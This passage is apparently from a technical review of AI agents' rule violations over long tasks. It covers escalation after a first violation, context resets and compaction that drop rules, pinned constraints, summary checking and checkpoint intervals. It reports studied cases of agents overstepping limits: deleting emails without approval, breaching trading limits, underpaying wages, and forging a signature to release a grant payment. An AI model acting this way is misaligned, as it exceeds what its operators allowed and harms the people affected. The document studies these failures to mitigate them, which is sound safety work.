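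The 76% for Gemini 3.1 Pro is harder to interpret. It fell to 47% when Rodríguez Salgado changed the order of the options, so part of it reflected where the harmful choices appeared in the list. He also tested safe histories only with the consistency sentence, not with the neutral prompt, so we can't tell how much of the remaining 47% the harmful history caused.

With the consistency sentence in place, the number of harmful actions needed to change a model's behaviour varied widely between models. One harmful action raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of choosing harm from 4% to 100%. Sonnet 4.6 reached 44% after one and 98% after two, while GPT-5.5 stayed at 3% or less after one and reached 76% after two. Some of these figures may be unstable, since Opus 4.7 chose harm about 70% of the time in this part of the study but 91% in the main experiment, with what appears to be the same set-up.

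The models had reasoning turned off and made one decision each, based on short histories the researcher had written. Sinha and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning could weaken the effect, but this may not hold for an agent that uses its earlier violation to justify the next one.

### What happens in runs nobody has edited

Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, analysed about 7,000 existing runs instead of using artificial histories. (A different Lee led the *Unfinished-Bench* paper.) In these runs, 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times, using tools such as email, calendars and databases. For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs had used, and counted a call to any other tool as a departure from the usual path. After such a departure, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be a departure too, more than double the usual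 rate.

An unusual tool call isn't necessarily an error, let alone a violation, and several may occur in a row because one part of the job needs them. The measured effect could also be short-lived. If each call depends only on the one before it, the 22.7-point difference falls to 5.2 points for the second call after the unusual one and 1.2 points for the third. The agent would then soon recover without a reset, unlike the contaminated agent in the two-state model.

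Lee also compared successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task, which controls for model ability and task difficulty. Failed runs strayed further from the usual path, but the difference was undetectable in the first half of the run and became statistically significant only at the three-quarter mark. This fits Lee's account of gradual drift, but it also fits an agent that gets into trouble for some other reason and then starts trying other tools.

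Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs that had followed the path least closely by the three-quarter mark would raise those runs' success rate by 8.8 percentage points, or about 2.9 points across all runs. This gain could occur without contamination, since a fresh attempt may do better than a run that is going badly simply because it starts without the bad work. A live monitor would need to know how long the run was going to be and have a set of earlier successful runs to define the path.

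In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) study rule-breaking itself. Their agent had to move files into an archive without touching any that were locked. A background program occasionally changed a file's lock and announced which file it had changed, but not whether the file was now locked, so the agent had to work this out from the history. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B tried to move or delete a locked file in 22.8% of its attempts. With reasoning, the rate was between 1.4% and 2.3%.

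The rate grew with the length of the episode mainly in the agent that didn't reason. Doubling the limit from eight turns to sixteen raised that agent's rate from 22.8% to 28.5%. With reasoning, the rate rose only from 1.4% to 1.7% if the earlier reasoning stayed in the context, but from about 1.9% to 4.6% if the software deleted that reasoning. Earlier violations may not have caused these increases, because the longer episodes also had seven lock changes to track instead of three.

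A second experiment isolated the effect of a false belief in the context. Mouseli and Moayedi took 75 moments at which the agent's own notes correctly described a file as unlocked, and then had the background program lock it. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 cases when the outdated note was still in its context and in 10 when it wasn't. With reasoning, it moved the file in 21 cases when the note was present. An outdated note can therefore triple the number of violations, even if it was correct when the agent wrote it.

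Some agents also carry memory from one job to the next. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (*Remembering More, Risking More*, 2026) froze an agent's memory after different numbers of past interactions. They gave each frozen copy the same test requests and compared its responses with those of an agent without memory. They counted a violation as memory-induced when only the agent with memory behaved unsafely and they could trace the unsafe content to its memory. These violations became more common as the memory grew, in office assistants and in agents with access to a user's files and passwords.

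This count leaves out cases in which memory prevented a violation, so it doesn't measure the net effect. The stored interactions were also routine, so the study is good evidence that an accumulated history can raise risk, but not that earlier violations do. In one example that comes closer to showing this, an agent writes a script to check a computer service and saves a note on how to run it. In a later session it follows its own note and exposes passwords. Clearing the context between the sessions wouldn't help, because the note is in a file.

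### Deviations by other agents

The deviation in an agent's context may also have come from another agent. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, most models read only wrong attempts written by other models, and their accuracy still generally fell. Rodríguez Salgado warns that a harmful history could also reach an agent through a log of actions shared by several agents, although he tested single decisions, not teams of agents.

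Resetting one agent in such a team may achieve very little, because the agent may see the deviation again in its teammates' messages on its next step. The operator would also have to reset the other agents that have seen the deviation and remove it from shared files and messages. Marking the deviation as wrong might not be enough, since marking a wrong attempt didn't restore the models' accuracy when the attempt stayed in the prompt.

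### When some jobs are riskier than others

A high rate of violations after the first can also arise without any contamination. Suppose 5% of jobs carry a violation rate of 0.05 per step and the other 95% a rate of 0.001. Within each job the rate never changes. The average rate at the first step is 0.00345. In 100,000 jobs, the first step produces 250 violations in the risky jobs and 95 in the others, so a violation there comes from a risky job with probability 250/345, or 72.5%. The expected rate for the rest of the job is then

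$$0.725 \times 0.05 + 0.275 \times 0.001 = 0.0365.$$

This is more than ten times the average at the start. Resetting the context at this point, with 999 steps left, would prevent no violations, because a fresh agent has the same job to do. An operator who blamed the context would expect the reset to prevent about 33. Differences between tasks make a constant hazard look like a falling one in Zhao's analysis, and here they make it look as if the context has been contaminated.

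The timing of the first violation is a partial check. In this example, few risky jobs run for long without a violation, so a late first violation probably comes from an ordinary job. Under contamination, the violation rate jumps to the same level no matter when the first violation occurs. The table compares the two cases, assuming a violation rate of 0.05 after contamination.

| Step of the first violation | Later rate if jobs differ | Later rate if the context is contaminated |
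|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0365 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.0100 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.0019 | 0.05 |
| 400 | 0.0010 | 0.05 |

A high violation rate after a late first violation would therefore count against this explanation. It wouldn't establish contamination, though, because the work itself may have become riskier at that point.

Differences between tasks could explain the results behind Yang's estimate that the error rate per call rises 7.1-fold after a failed attempt. The estimate is based on the coding agent Verdent, which solved 76.1% of the tasks in a software benchmark on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the tasks were equally hard and each retry started clean, it would be expected to solve 98.6% within three. Yang attributes the 17.4-point gap to contamination from the failed attempts. But Verdent would get the same results without contamination if it had no chance of solving 18.8% of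 the tasks and a 93.7% chance on each attempt at the rest. In that case, clearing the context would gain nothing.

Two other coding agents in Yang's paper, USEagent and OpenHands, started every retry with a fresh context. They fell even further short of the same kind of prediction, by 37.2 and 34.9 percentage points over five attempts. Yang attributes these gaps to differences in task difficulty and treats them as a separate problem, but such differences presumably affect Verdent's results too. If we put USEagent's results into Yang's contamination formula, the agent's success rate appears to fall from 33.2% on the first attempt to about 7% on each retry. The formula would therefore indicate contamination even though no failed attempt was in the context.

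### When the task itself creates the pressure

The pressure to break a rule can also change partway through a job. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran their email assistant on 1,867 emails from an Enron employee's mailbox, covering the period before the company's collapse. Violations accumulated faster as the assistant worked through the messages, but this also happened with a version that had no memory. The emails themselves had become more numerous and more sensitive.

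Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, created such pressure deliberately. Eight models each managed an investment portfolio for 30 periods. Each had a memory of earlier periods and a limit on how much it could hold in one risky asset. The return target rose every ten periods. In the first ten, every model kept to the limit. In the next ten, the target was too high to reach with permitted trades, and seven of the eight models broke the limit in 90% to 100% of their trades. In a control group with a fixed target, no model ever broke the limit.

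Five of the models broke the limit in every trade of the second phase, including the first one under the new target, when their memory contained only compliant trades. For these models, an earlier violation can't have caused the jump in risk. One of them, Qwen3-Max, broke the limit less often in the third phase (60% of trades, down from 100%), despite a higher target and a memory full of violations.

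The record of such a run could easily lead someone to overestimate how much resets would help. GPT-5.4 made ten compliant trades followed by twenty violations. Fitting the two-state model to this run gives a violation rate of about 0.09 per trade before the first violation and 1 after it. Under the model, resets would prevent about 17 violations in the 19 trades after the first violation. Ling and colleagues didn't test resets, but a fresh agent with the same impossible target would probably have broken the limit on its first trade.

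In a second task, the agents set wages, and the target eventually fell below the legal minimum. Three of the eight models, including GPT-5.4, never paid less than the minimum, while the other five paid less in 47% to 100% of decisions in the last phase. The same model can therefore deviate under pressure in one task but not in another, so its deviation rate on one kind of task is a poor guide to its rate on other kinds.

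Instructions to keep going have a similar effect. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* tested four models on tasks that nobody could complete within the rules, such as shrinking a database that contained too many legally protected records. Instructions and reminders to finish raised the share of runs with a violation from 29.2% to 58.3%. Lee and colleagues also examined 439 pairs of runs in which the agent broke the rule only under pressure to finish. Half of the violations came after the initial instruction but before any reminder, so the reminders aren't the only cause.

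In one of their runs, the agent had to pay out a research grant, but one of two required signatures was missing. It tried to sign in the name of someone authorised to do so, and the tool refused. It then stopped and reported the missing signature. After a second reminder to finish, it released the payment through a procedure meant only for payments that a bank had returned. This looks just like contamination, and the first violation may have made the second easier, but the missing signature and the demand to finish could account for both. Restarting the agent with the same instruction would remove neither the demand nor the problem of the missing signature.

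### Forking a run at its first violation

To separate these explanations, researchers can continue the same run with and without its history. When an agent commits its first violation, they save its context, its files and the state of any connected systems. They then let one copy of the agent continue with the full history and another continue from the same files after the kind of reset the operator would use in practice. In live work, where only one continuation is possible, they choose between the two at random so that the most worrying runs don't all get reset. A reviewer who doesn't know whether a run was reset then counts the violations over, say, the next 50 steps.

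Both copies have the same job, the same work left and the same damage from the first violation. If jobs only differ in risk, both copies will keep breaking rules at the same rate. For the mixed jobs above, that rate averages 0.0365 per step after a violation at the first step. The rates will also match if an impossible target is the cause. If the history is the cause, the copy that keeps it will break more rules. In the running example, with a contaminated rate of 0.05 per step, that copy has a 92% chance of another violation within 50 steps, compared with 5% for the copy without the history.

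A difference this large takes very few forks to detect. With ten first violations, five continued each way, the test has about an 87% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. Collecting the ten first violations takes the longest, about 10,000 clean steps at a rate of 0.001 per step. If the history only doubles the rate, from 0.001 to 0.002, the test needs about 480 forks in each group. But in that case resetting after every violation prevents at most 0.6 violations over the next 600 steps, so an operator who fails to detect the doubling loses little.

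Besides removing the violation, a reset shortens the context and discards what the agent has learned. A third copy can help separate these effects if researchers keep its history at full length but replace the violation with a permitted action. If this copy is as safe as the reset copy, the violation was the main problem. If it is as risky as the copy with the original history, removing the violation alone isn't enough. The edited history has to match the outside world, because a record that shows an unpaid invoice will confuse an agent whose bank account shows the payment. This is easiest with violations that a monitor blocked before they took effect.

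Mouseli and Moayedi ran a similar test, although they didn't choose moments just after a violation. They took 400 saved decisions for each of two models and repeated them with and without the agent's earlier replies and reasoning. Both versions kept the record of its commands and their results. When the agent had to act without new reasoning, removing the earlier text raised Qwen3-8B's violations from 1.25 to 5.25 per 100 decisions, and Qwen3.5-9B's from 1.25 to 9.75. Part of the difference came from agents with the earlier text attempting fewer moves, including safe ones. But the deleted text also contained useful notes on which files were locked, so a copy that loses its history could be more dangerous than one that keeps it.

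## What a context reset removes and what it loses

In the running example, resetting after a violation at step 400 and after every later one prevents 29.4 violations, but only if each fresh run starts at the clean rate of 0.001. To start at that rate, the reset has to remove the violation from the context and keep the rules. Many resets in current agents tend to do the reverse, because they discard old text and keep recent text. The rules are usually near the beginning, stated before the work starts, while the violation that triggers a reset is among the latest entries.

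### Five kinds of reset

Full clearing deletes the whole conversation. The agent starts again with whatever the harness sends at the beginning of every run, such as the operator's instructions (the system prompt). A goal or rule that the user gave during the conversation is lost unless the harness sends it again. The agent's progress, and any damage it did, remain only in files and outside systems.

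On some tasks, deleting an agent's entire history can improve its accuracy. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, tested three open models on questions that needed long web searches. When they deleted the search history each time it filled 30% of the context window, average accuracy rose by 1.6 to 3.2 percentage points over runs with no resets. The gain was 4.6 to 6.5 points when they kept the last three turns, and 4.7 to 5.8 when they replaced the history with a summary. The tests did not measure whether the models followed rules.

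A sliding window keeps the latest turns and drops the rest, including the goal and the rules unless the harness exempts them. A violation also drops out eventually, but a contaminated run usually produces another one first. With a window of 50 steps and a contaminated violation rate of 0.05 per step, this happens about 92% of the time. A short window kept one model accurate for longer in the running-total task, but that doesn't guarantee that violations will clear from the window.

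Pruning deletes the results of old tool calls, which take up much of an agent's context. The UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction*, a guide to its testing software Inspect, describes a version that keeps the three most recent results by default. This version also removes the model's reasoning from all but the latest turn. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a similar option for Claude. Pruning leaves most of the record of a violation in place. If the agent deleted a file, for example, the command is part of the tool call, and Inspect's default settings clear only the result. Pruning also keeps rules from the user, but it can delete a rule that the agent read in a policy document, because that text is a tool result.

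Compaction usually keeps the goal and the next steps, because the summary is meant to let the work continue. It keeps the rules and the violation only if the model included them in the summary.

The last kind is a fresh agent with a handoff note. Anthropic used it with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work early as it approached its context limit. Compaction didn't fix this, so Anthropic switched to fresh agents. Each starts without the old context and has only the information in the handoff note, the files and the standing instructions. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* later cites these resets as an example of how assumptions about a model's weaknesses can become outdated as models improve.

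| Reset | Goal | Rules | Progress | Record of the violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full clearing | Only if sent again | Only if sent again | Only in files | Gone from the context |
| Sliding window | Lost with age unless exempt | Lost with age unless exempt | Recent part | Stays until it is old |
| Pruning | Kept | Kept unless read from a file | Mostly kept | Mostly kept |
| Summary | Usually kept | Often lost | Kept in outline | Depends on the summary |
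| Fresh agent with handoff | If in the note | If in the note or sent again | If in the note or files | Depends on the note |

Products differ in what they keep when they summarize the context. Inspect keeps the system prompt and the original task word for word. In tests described below, the open-source coding agent OpenCode replaced everything except the system prompt with a summary, so rules in the user's first message survived only if the summary restated them.

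Claude Code is in between. According to Anthropic's documentation, it reloads CLAUDE.md, the project's main file of standing instructions, after each compaction. Rules that apply only to particular folders or files end up in the summarised part, so the documentation advises moving any rule that must persist into CLAUDE.md. Claude Code also rereads up to five files that the agent has read or edited, starting with the most recently modified, so if the violation was a forbidden edit, the edited file may return to the context immediately.

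### What triggers compaction

Most agents compact when the window is nearly full. Inspect does so at 90% by default, and Claude Code as it approaches its limit, though the user can choose an earlier point. Other systems compact at a fixed interval, such as every 30% of the window. AWS's *Compaction*, which covers Claude models on Amazon's cloud, lets developers set any threshold of 50,000 tokens or more.

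The model can also decide for itself when to compact. In Li and colleagues' system, the harness regularly prompts the model to decide, using a checklist. The model should compact when it has just finished a subtask, but not when stuck or in the middle of a derivation. This scored 4.5 to 4.9 points higher in the web searches than summaries at fixed intervals. Without the checklist, one of the models did no better than with a fixed interval.

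None of these triggers responds to a violation. The checklist could even delay a useful reset, because a stuck agent may break a rule to get moving again. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a more suitable option, in which the developer's own software requests the summary. An operator could connect this to a violation detector. The same feature can keep the last few turns word for word, but the operator should not use that setting after a violation, because those turns will contain the violation.

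Compaction can be frequent even if nobody schedules a reset. In the OpenCode tests, with a threshold of 160,000 tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex compacted about 28 times per run on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 about five times. On one benchmark, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted every 15 to 25 steps. At that rate, the 1,000-step job would involve 40 to 67 compactions.

### Rules that disappear from the summary

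In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether models still follow a rule after a summary replaces the history that contained it. (A different Chen led the work on Slipstream.) Each session began with a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, followed by a long stretch of harmless work and then a request to do the forbidden thing. A program checked the model's tool call for the forbidden effect, so the results don't depend on another model's judgement. The table shows how often each model broke the rule. Each figure covers 27 sessions.

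| Model | No rule stated | Rule in full history | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6 | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

The models broke the rule because the summary left it out. The five models whose summaries a judge checked broke the rule in none of the 90 sessions where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 where it didn't. Some of these sessions included text designed to make the summary omit the rule. Three judges re-examined 81 sessions and found almost the same split, 0% and 40%. The best evidence is that GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of sessions when its summary lacked the rule and in none when Chen put it back.

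DeepSeek-V4 broke the rule more often after compaction than in sessions where nobody had stated a rule. Chen suggests this happens because the summary omits the rule but presents the pending task as normal. With only 27 sessions in each group, the difference could also be due to chance.

Compaction mainly increased violations of rules specific to an organisation, such as a $100 spending limit, where the rate rose from 0% to 50%. The rate rose by 6 percentage points for actions that models often refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. A safety test that covers only actions models often refuse would therefore miss most of the problem.

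Chen also swapped the summaries between models. As an agent, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of sessions with its own summaries and in 53% with DeepSeek's, so its good result in the table is due in large part to how it writes summaries. The agent matters too. With DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rule in 93% of sessions and Claude in 33%. Chen therefore goes too far in concluding that violations depend on the model that writes the summary and not on the agent.

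The violation rate also depended on the kind of reset. It reached 38% when the harness kept only recent turns and 26% with a summary, but stayed at 0% when the harness kept both the recent turns and the oldest one, which contained the rule. It also didn't rise when the rule was in a system prompt that the harness preserved.

Every session behind the 30% violation rate contained a request for the forbidden action, and Chen deliberately used very short summaries, so the rate isn't an estimate of how often a working agent breaks rules after compaction. Lengthening the summaries from 15 words to 300 raised the share that kept the rule from 23% to 88% and lowered violations from 28% to 7%. But losses built up with repeated compaction, and violations reached 78% after four rounds.

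### The inbox that the agent was told not to touch

The user doesn't have to request the forbidden action. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent built on the open model gpt-oss-120b to go through 460 emails and suggest which to delete, and told it "don't act until I tell you to". (This is a different Wang from the one behind *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*.) The harness compacted the context once it passed 100,000 tokens. A scripted user then wrote "Keep going" or something similar, but never approved a deletion.

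The agent deleted no emails before compaction, but afterwards it deleted some in 30 of 100 sessions. The summary still contained the instruction to wait in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%), about the same share as in Chen's tests. In one case, the summary turned the request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional emails and spam.

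The 100 sessions continue only 20 histories, each with five different follow-up messages, so they provide less evidence than 100 independent sessions would. Finding no deletions in 20 histories is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The study also has no comparison group that continued past 100,000 tokens without compaction, so part of the increase may be due to the work being at a later stage.

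Wang and colleagues then tested the summaries more broadly by inserting rules into histories of about 100,000 tokens. On average, the summaries kept only 17% of the rules. Results weren't much better on coding tasks that already contained rules, where no method kept more than 28.6%. The methods shrank the histories by a factor of 182 on average.

Compacting earlier may not preserve more rules over a long run. For one set of histories, the best method kept about 90% of rules at 10,000 tokens but only 36% at 100,000. However, an agent that compacts every 10,000 tokens does so ten times by 100,000. If a rule has a 0.9 probability of surviving each compaction, it has a 0.35 probability of surviving all ten, which is about the same as for a single compaction at 100,000. This assumes that the probability is the same each time, which the study didn't test.

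### Good scores, missing rules

The loss may not show up in benchmark scores. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested recent commercial models in OpenCode on tasks lasting several hours. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction happened at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. The exception was GPT-5.3-Codex, whose score for reproducing research papers fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 at the lowest threshold.

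In one of the benchmarks, the agent must rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. Three rules forbid copying the original program, using the internet and submitting unoriginal work. On average, the first summary was missing 0.92 of these rules and the tenth was missing 1.93, despite a prompt to include constraints that should persist.

On average, GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries lacked 2.73 of the three rules, GPT-5.4's lacked 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6's lacked 0.51. These differences probably account for part of the rise in missing rules between the first summary and the tenth, because Opus compacts less often and the later summaries come mostly from the two models that lose the most rules.

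Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in 44 coding sessions with real users. Compaction lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, compared with 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out from its files what it was building, but not a rule that exists only in the conversation.

It is less clear that the lost rules led to more cheating. According to the paper's main text, cheating began before the first compaction, which would rule out lost rules as the cause. The detailed figures support this only for Claude Opus 4.6, which first broke a rule before any compaction in 10 of 12 runs with violations. GPT-5.4 did so in 1 of 11 and GPT-5.3-Codex in 0 of 10. Most of the two GPT models' first violations came after a summary that had lost the rule, but their summaries lost most rules nearly every time, so the timing is weak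 evidence that the loss caused the violations.

A better test compares lost and surviving rules in runs where the agent had broken no rules before the first compaction. Between that compaction and the next, agents broke a rule in 0.6% of cases where the summary had lost it (23 of 3,940) and in 0.3% where it hadn't (3 of 1,040). A difference this small could be due to chance. The comparison also mixes models, and those that lose more rules may break more rules for other reasons.

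These results are compatible with the much larger effect in *Governance Decay*. Chen's sessions all ended with a request that the agent had no reason to refuse except the rule. An agent rebuilding a program, however, may go hundreds of steps without any reason to use the internet, and during those steps it makes no difference whether the rule about internet use is in its context.

### When a lossy reset still pays

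Suppose resets lose some rules, and this triples the clean rate from 0.001 to 0.003. That would happen if one step in 150 brought a request like those in Chen's tests and the agent complied 30% of the time, which would add 0.002 violations per step. The first 50 steps still have a rate of 0.001 because no reset has happened yet. The table gives the expected number of violations in the 1,000-step job, with a contaminated rate of 0.05 in the last column.

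| Policy | Constant hazard | Deviation-triggered escalation |
|---|---|---|
| No resets | 1.0 | 19.0 |
| Every 50 steps, rules kept | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Every 50 steps, rules lost | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| After every violation, rules kept | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| After every violation, rules lost | 1.7 | 1.7 |

A scheduled reset that loses rules still prevents about 13 violations per job under escalation, but adds about two under constant hazard. An operator who doesn't know which model applies needs to estimate the contaminated rate, because with these figures, resetting every 50 steps reduces violations only if that rate is above about 0.007, or seven times the original clean rate.

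The chance of a job with no violations falls in either case. Escalation can't affect the chance of a first violation, but a higher clean rate increases it. Scheduled resets that lose rules therefore raise the chance of at least one violation from 63.2% to 94.5%. Such resets are a bad choice for an operator to whom a single leaked record would be a disaster, even if contamination is severe.

A triggered reset leaves clean runs alone, so losing rules does less harm. It prevents violations as long as the rate after the reset, $a'$, is below the contaminated rate $b$. At step 400 with $a'$ = 0.003, it prevents 28.2 violations, nearly as many as a perfect reset. But if $b$ is 0.002, the same reset adds 0.6 violations. Scheduled resets can tolerate less rule loss because they also raise the violation rate in clean runs. With $b$ = 0.05, resetting every 50 steps stops being worthwhile once $a'$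 reaches about 0.011.

### Should the summary mention the violation?

A summary written after a violation can describe it or leave it out. A description could warn the next run, but it could also carry over the pattern that the reset was meant to remove.

Developers often favour a warning about past mistakes. In a default summary prompt, now deprecated, Anthropic asked for information that would prevent "repeated mistakes", and it advises users who restart after failed corrections to put the lesson into the new prompt. Some experiments suggest that mentioning past violations is safe for the strongest models. In Rodríguez Salgado's tests, a history of harmful actions had little effect on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 unless the prompt told them to stay consistent with it. A summary that describes a violation and then tells the agent to continue in the same way might have a similar effect, although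 he didn't test summaries.

The evidence against mentioning the violation in the summary comes mostly from task errors. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, models did worse when the prompt included a failed attempt, even when they were told it was wrong. A summary could also preserve a false belief, as the outdated notes did in Mouseli and Moayedi's experiment. The model that writes the summary is often the one that broke the rule, and it works from the contaminated context. Salle and colleagues note that an agent in the middle of a forbidden action may have little incentive to restate the rule against it.

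None of these experiments compares two summaries that differ only in whether they mention a violation. An operator could test this by continuing the same saved run from each summary. Whether the mention is worth including depends on how much it raises the risk. If it doubles the clean rate to 0.002 violations per step, it adds 0.6 violations on average over the next 600 steps, which a useful warning could easily offset. If it keeps the run at the contaminated rate of 0.05, the reset doesn't lower the violation rate at all.

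Until there is direct evidence, the most sensible summary probably gives the consequence and the rule but leaves out why and how the agent broke the rule. For example, the next agent could read that payment 17 went out with one signature and someone must review it, and that every payment needs two signatures. Without the first fact, the agent might pay again or rely on a payment that the bank is about to reverse. The full account belongs in a log for the operator. Inspect already keeps the complete history after compaction, although the model sees only the shortened version.

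### Pinned constraints

Because a summary may not preserve the rules reliably, the harness can store a rule outside the conversation and reinsert it word for word after every reset. This is called a pinned constraint. In Chen's tests, pinning brought violations back to 0% for all seven models and added about 47 tokens per compaction. It didn't make the agents overcautious. They carried out 99% of permitted actions with a pinned rule, compared with 90% when the rule was just part of the history.

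The operator can list rules known in advance, but rules that come up in conversation have to be identified as they appear. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and add any lasting instruction to a list, which the harness attached to every summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of the inserted rules. In a test with two possible answers, agents chose the one that followed the rule about 54% of the time after ordinary compaction, little better than guessing. With the list, they chose it 93% to 96% of the time.

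The list did worst with rules about actions, such as waiting for approval before sending a message, and missed about 12% of them. Losing these rules is most likely to do damage outside the conversation. The published procedure adds rules and filters out duplicates, but it has no step for deleting a rule the user has withdrawn. Pinning also requires a rule that someone can quote, so it can't protect an understanding that built up over a conversation without anyone stating it.

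An agent may break a rule even when the rule is in its context. In the inbox experiment, repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In some of those 13, the agent either wrote something resembling an approval itself and then acted on it, or asked for confirmation and deleted emails in the same turn. A deletion tool that required a recorded approval would have stopped these deletions, whatever the summary contained.

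An attacker who can add text to what an agent reads may also get a rule left out of the summary, or convince the agent that a pinned rule no longer applies.

### Checking a summary before the agent uses it

Errors in a summary are hard to notice because the agent's later behaviour is consistent with the faulty summary. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave a second file alone. In the summary, this became an instruction to remove the function everywhere. The agent did so, and the code broke. About 90% of the failures they found were omissions, and most of the rest were distortions like this one.

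The Slipstream system checks its summary of the agent's context against what the agent does without the summary. While one process writes the summary, the agent continues working with its full context, usually for two to four steps. A judge model then checks whether the summary supports the same plan as those steps and contains the facts and constraints that the agent used in them. If it fails either test, the system repairs the summary before the agent switches to it.

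This raised task success by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points over ordinary compaction. Letting the agent work in parallel without the judge saved time but didn't improve accuracy, so the gain came from the check. The judge rejected only 1% to 9% of summaries, and in one set of coding tests, models a third of the agent's size or smaller did the job almost as well. However, the agents were fairly small models, the coding tests compacted at just 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, and none of the tests measured violations.

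The method suits facts that the agent needs right away. In the coding tasks, 88% of the errors that compaction caused first appeared within three steps. But a rule about payments may not matter for another 300 steps. If it applies on one step in 150, the chance that it applies during a four-step check is under 3%. The judge could still notice that the rule was missing if the agent happened to mention it in its reasoning, but an operator can't count on that. For known rules, checking the new context against the pinned list is simpler and more reliable.

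After a violation, this kind of check can work against the reset. The judge uses the agent's continued behaviour as the standard. If the agent plans to release the next payment with one signature too, a summary that keeps this plan passes and one that drops it may fail. The agent also keeps acting while the check runs. A triggered reset should therefore stop the agent first, then judge the new context by the rules and the actual state of the files rather than by the agent's plan.

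## Checkpoints: where and when to restart, and what cannot be undone

An operator can restart a stopped agent from a saved checkpoint instead of a summary. The checkpoint restores the original text, so it keeps every earlier rule word for word, whereas summaries often drop some. Operators use checkpoints to avoid starting over after a late failure and to return a contaminated run to a clean state. A recent checkpoint preserves more work, but escaping contamination requires one from before the first deviation, which may be much older.

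### How often to save

Frequent checkpoints waste effort on saving, and rare ones waste work that the agent has to redo. Suppose a checkpoint costs as much as $C$ steps, and failures come at random, once every $M$ steps on average. With a checkpoint every $T$ steps, saving costs $C/T$ per step. A failure comes about halfway between two checkpoints on average and destroys $T/2$ steps of work, which adds $T/2M$ per step. The total is

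$$\frac{C}{T}+\frac{T}{2M},$$

which is lowest when the two terms are equal, at

$$T=\sqrt{2CM}.$$

Young derived this formula for ordinary computer jobs in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974). At one IBM installation, jobs failed every 14.7 hours on average and a checkpoint took 15 seconds, so the best interval between checkpoints was 21 minutes. Engineers have used the formula ever since, according to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024).

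If a checkpoint takes two steps and an agent fails once every 1,000 steps on average, the best interval between checkpoints is 63 steps. A 1,000-step job then takes about 1,066 steps on average, including checkpoints and repeated work. If every failure sent the agent back to the start, the job would take about 1,720. *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (Daly, 2006) also allows for repeated failures within one interval and failures during a restart, and its formula gives 62 steps. Restart time doesn't affect the best interval.

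Checkpoints for agents can take far less time than two steps. *SPROUT* (2026), a system for training software agents, runs each attempt in its own small virtual machine and saves only the parts of the disk that changed during each turn. If a checkpoint takes less than about 1/2,000 of the time of a step, saving after every step is optimal under Young's formula.

A log of the agent's commands is a poor substitute for a saved state. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild the states of coding agents by rerunning their commands. They could exactly reproduce only 70 of 94 runs, because some commands print something different each time.

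### What a restore does to later risk

Young's formula assumes that failures are random and that the operator notices each one at once. Under constant hazard, restoring a checkpoint saves work but, like any other reset, doesn't make the agent safer.

Under deviation-triggered escalation, restoring a clean checkpoint lowers later risk, as a reset does, and repeating the lost work adds very little risk. If an agent in the running example commits its first violation at step 400 and the latest checkpoint is from step 378, repeating the 22 steps adds 0.02 expected violations.

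The best interval for scheduled resets has the same square-root form as Young's checkpoint interval, but it is shorter when contamination is more severe. Young's interval depends only on how long a checkpoint takes to save and how often failures occur, so an operator can't use it to decide how often to clear the context.

Young noted that real failures tend to cluster, because people think they have fixed the cause when they haven't. Restoring an agent to a checkpoint that already contains the cause of its violation could make violations cluster in the same way.

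### Why the latest checkpoint may be the wrong one

A deviation can go unnoticed for a long time while the system keeps saving checkpoints that contain it. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the AI annotator also marked the earliest fault that led to the failure. In the 88 runs from the larger of two collections, the fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before a symptom became visible was 67% of the run's length.

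In a 1,000-step run with those proportions, the fault would enter at step 180 and become visible at step 850. An operator who saved a checkpoint every 63 steps would have 13 by then, but only the first two would predate the fault. If the operator had kept only the latest few, all of them would come after it.

A good monitor could shorten this delay. Wang and colleagues define the symptom as the step where the agent delivers its faulty final output or the run ends, so by definition the delay covers most of the rest of the run. In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 32 of those it was already there when the error occurred. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs.

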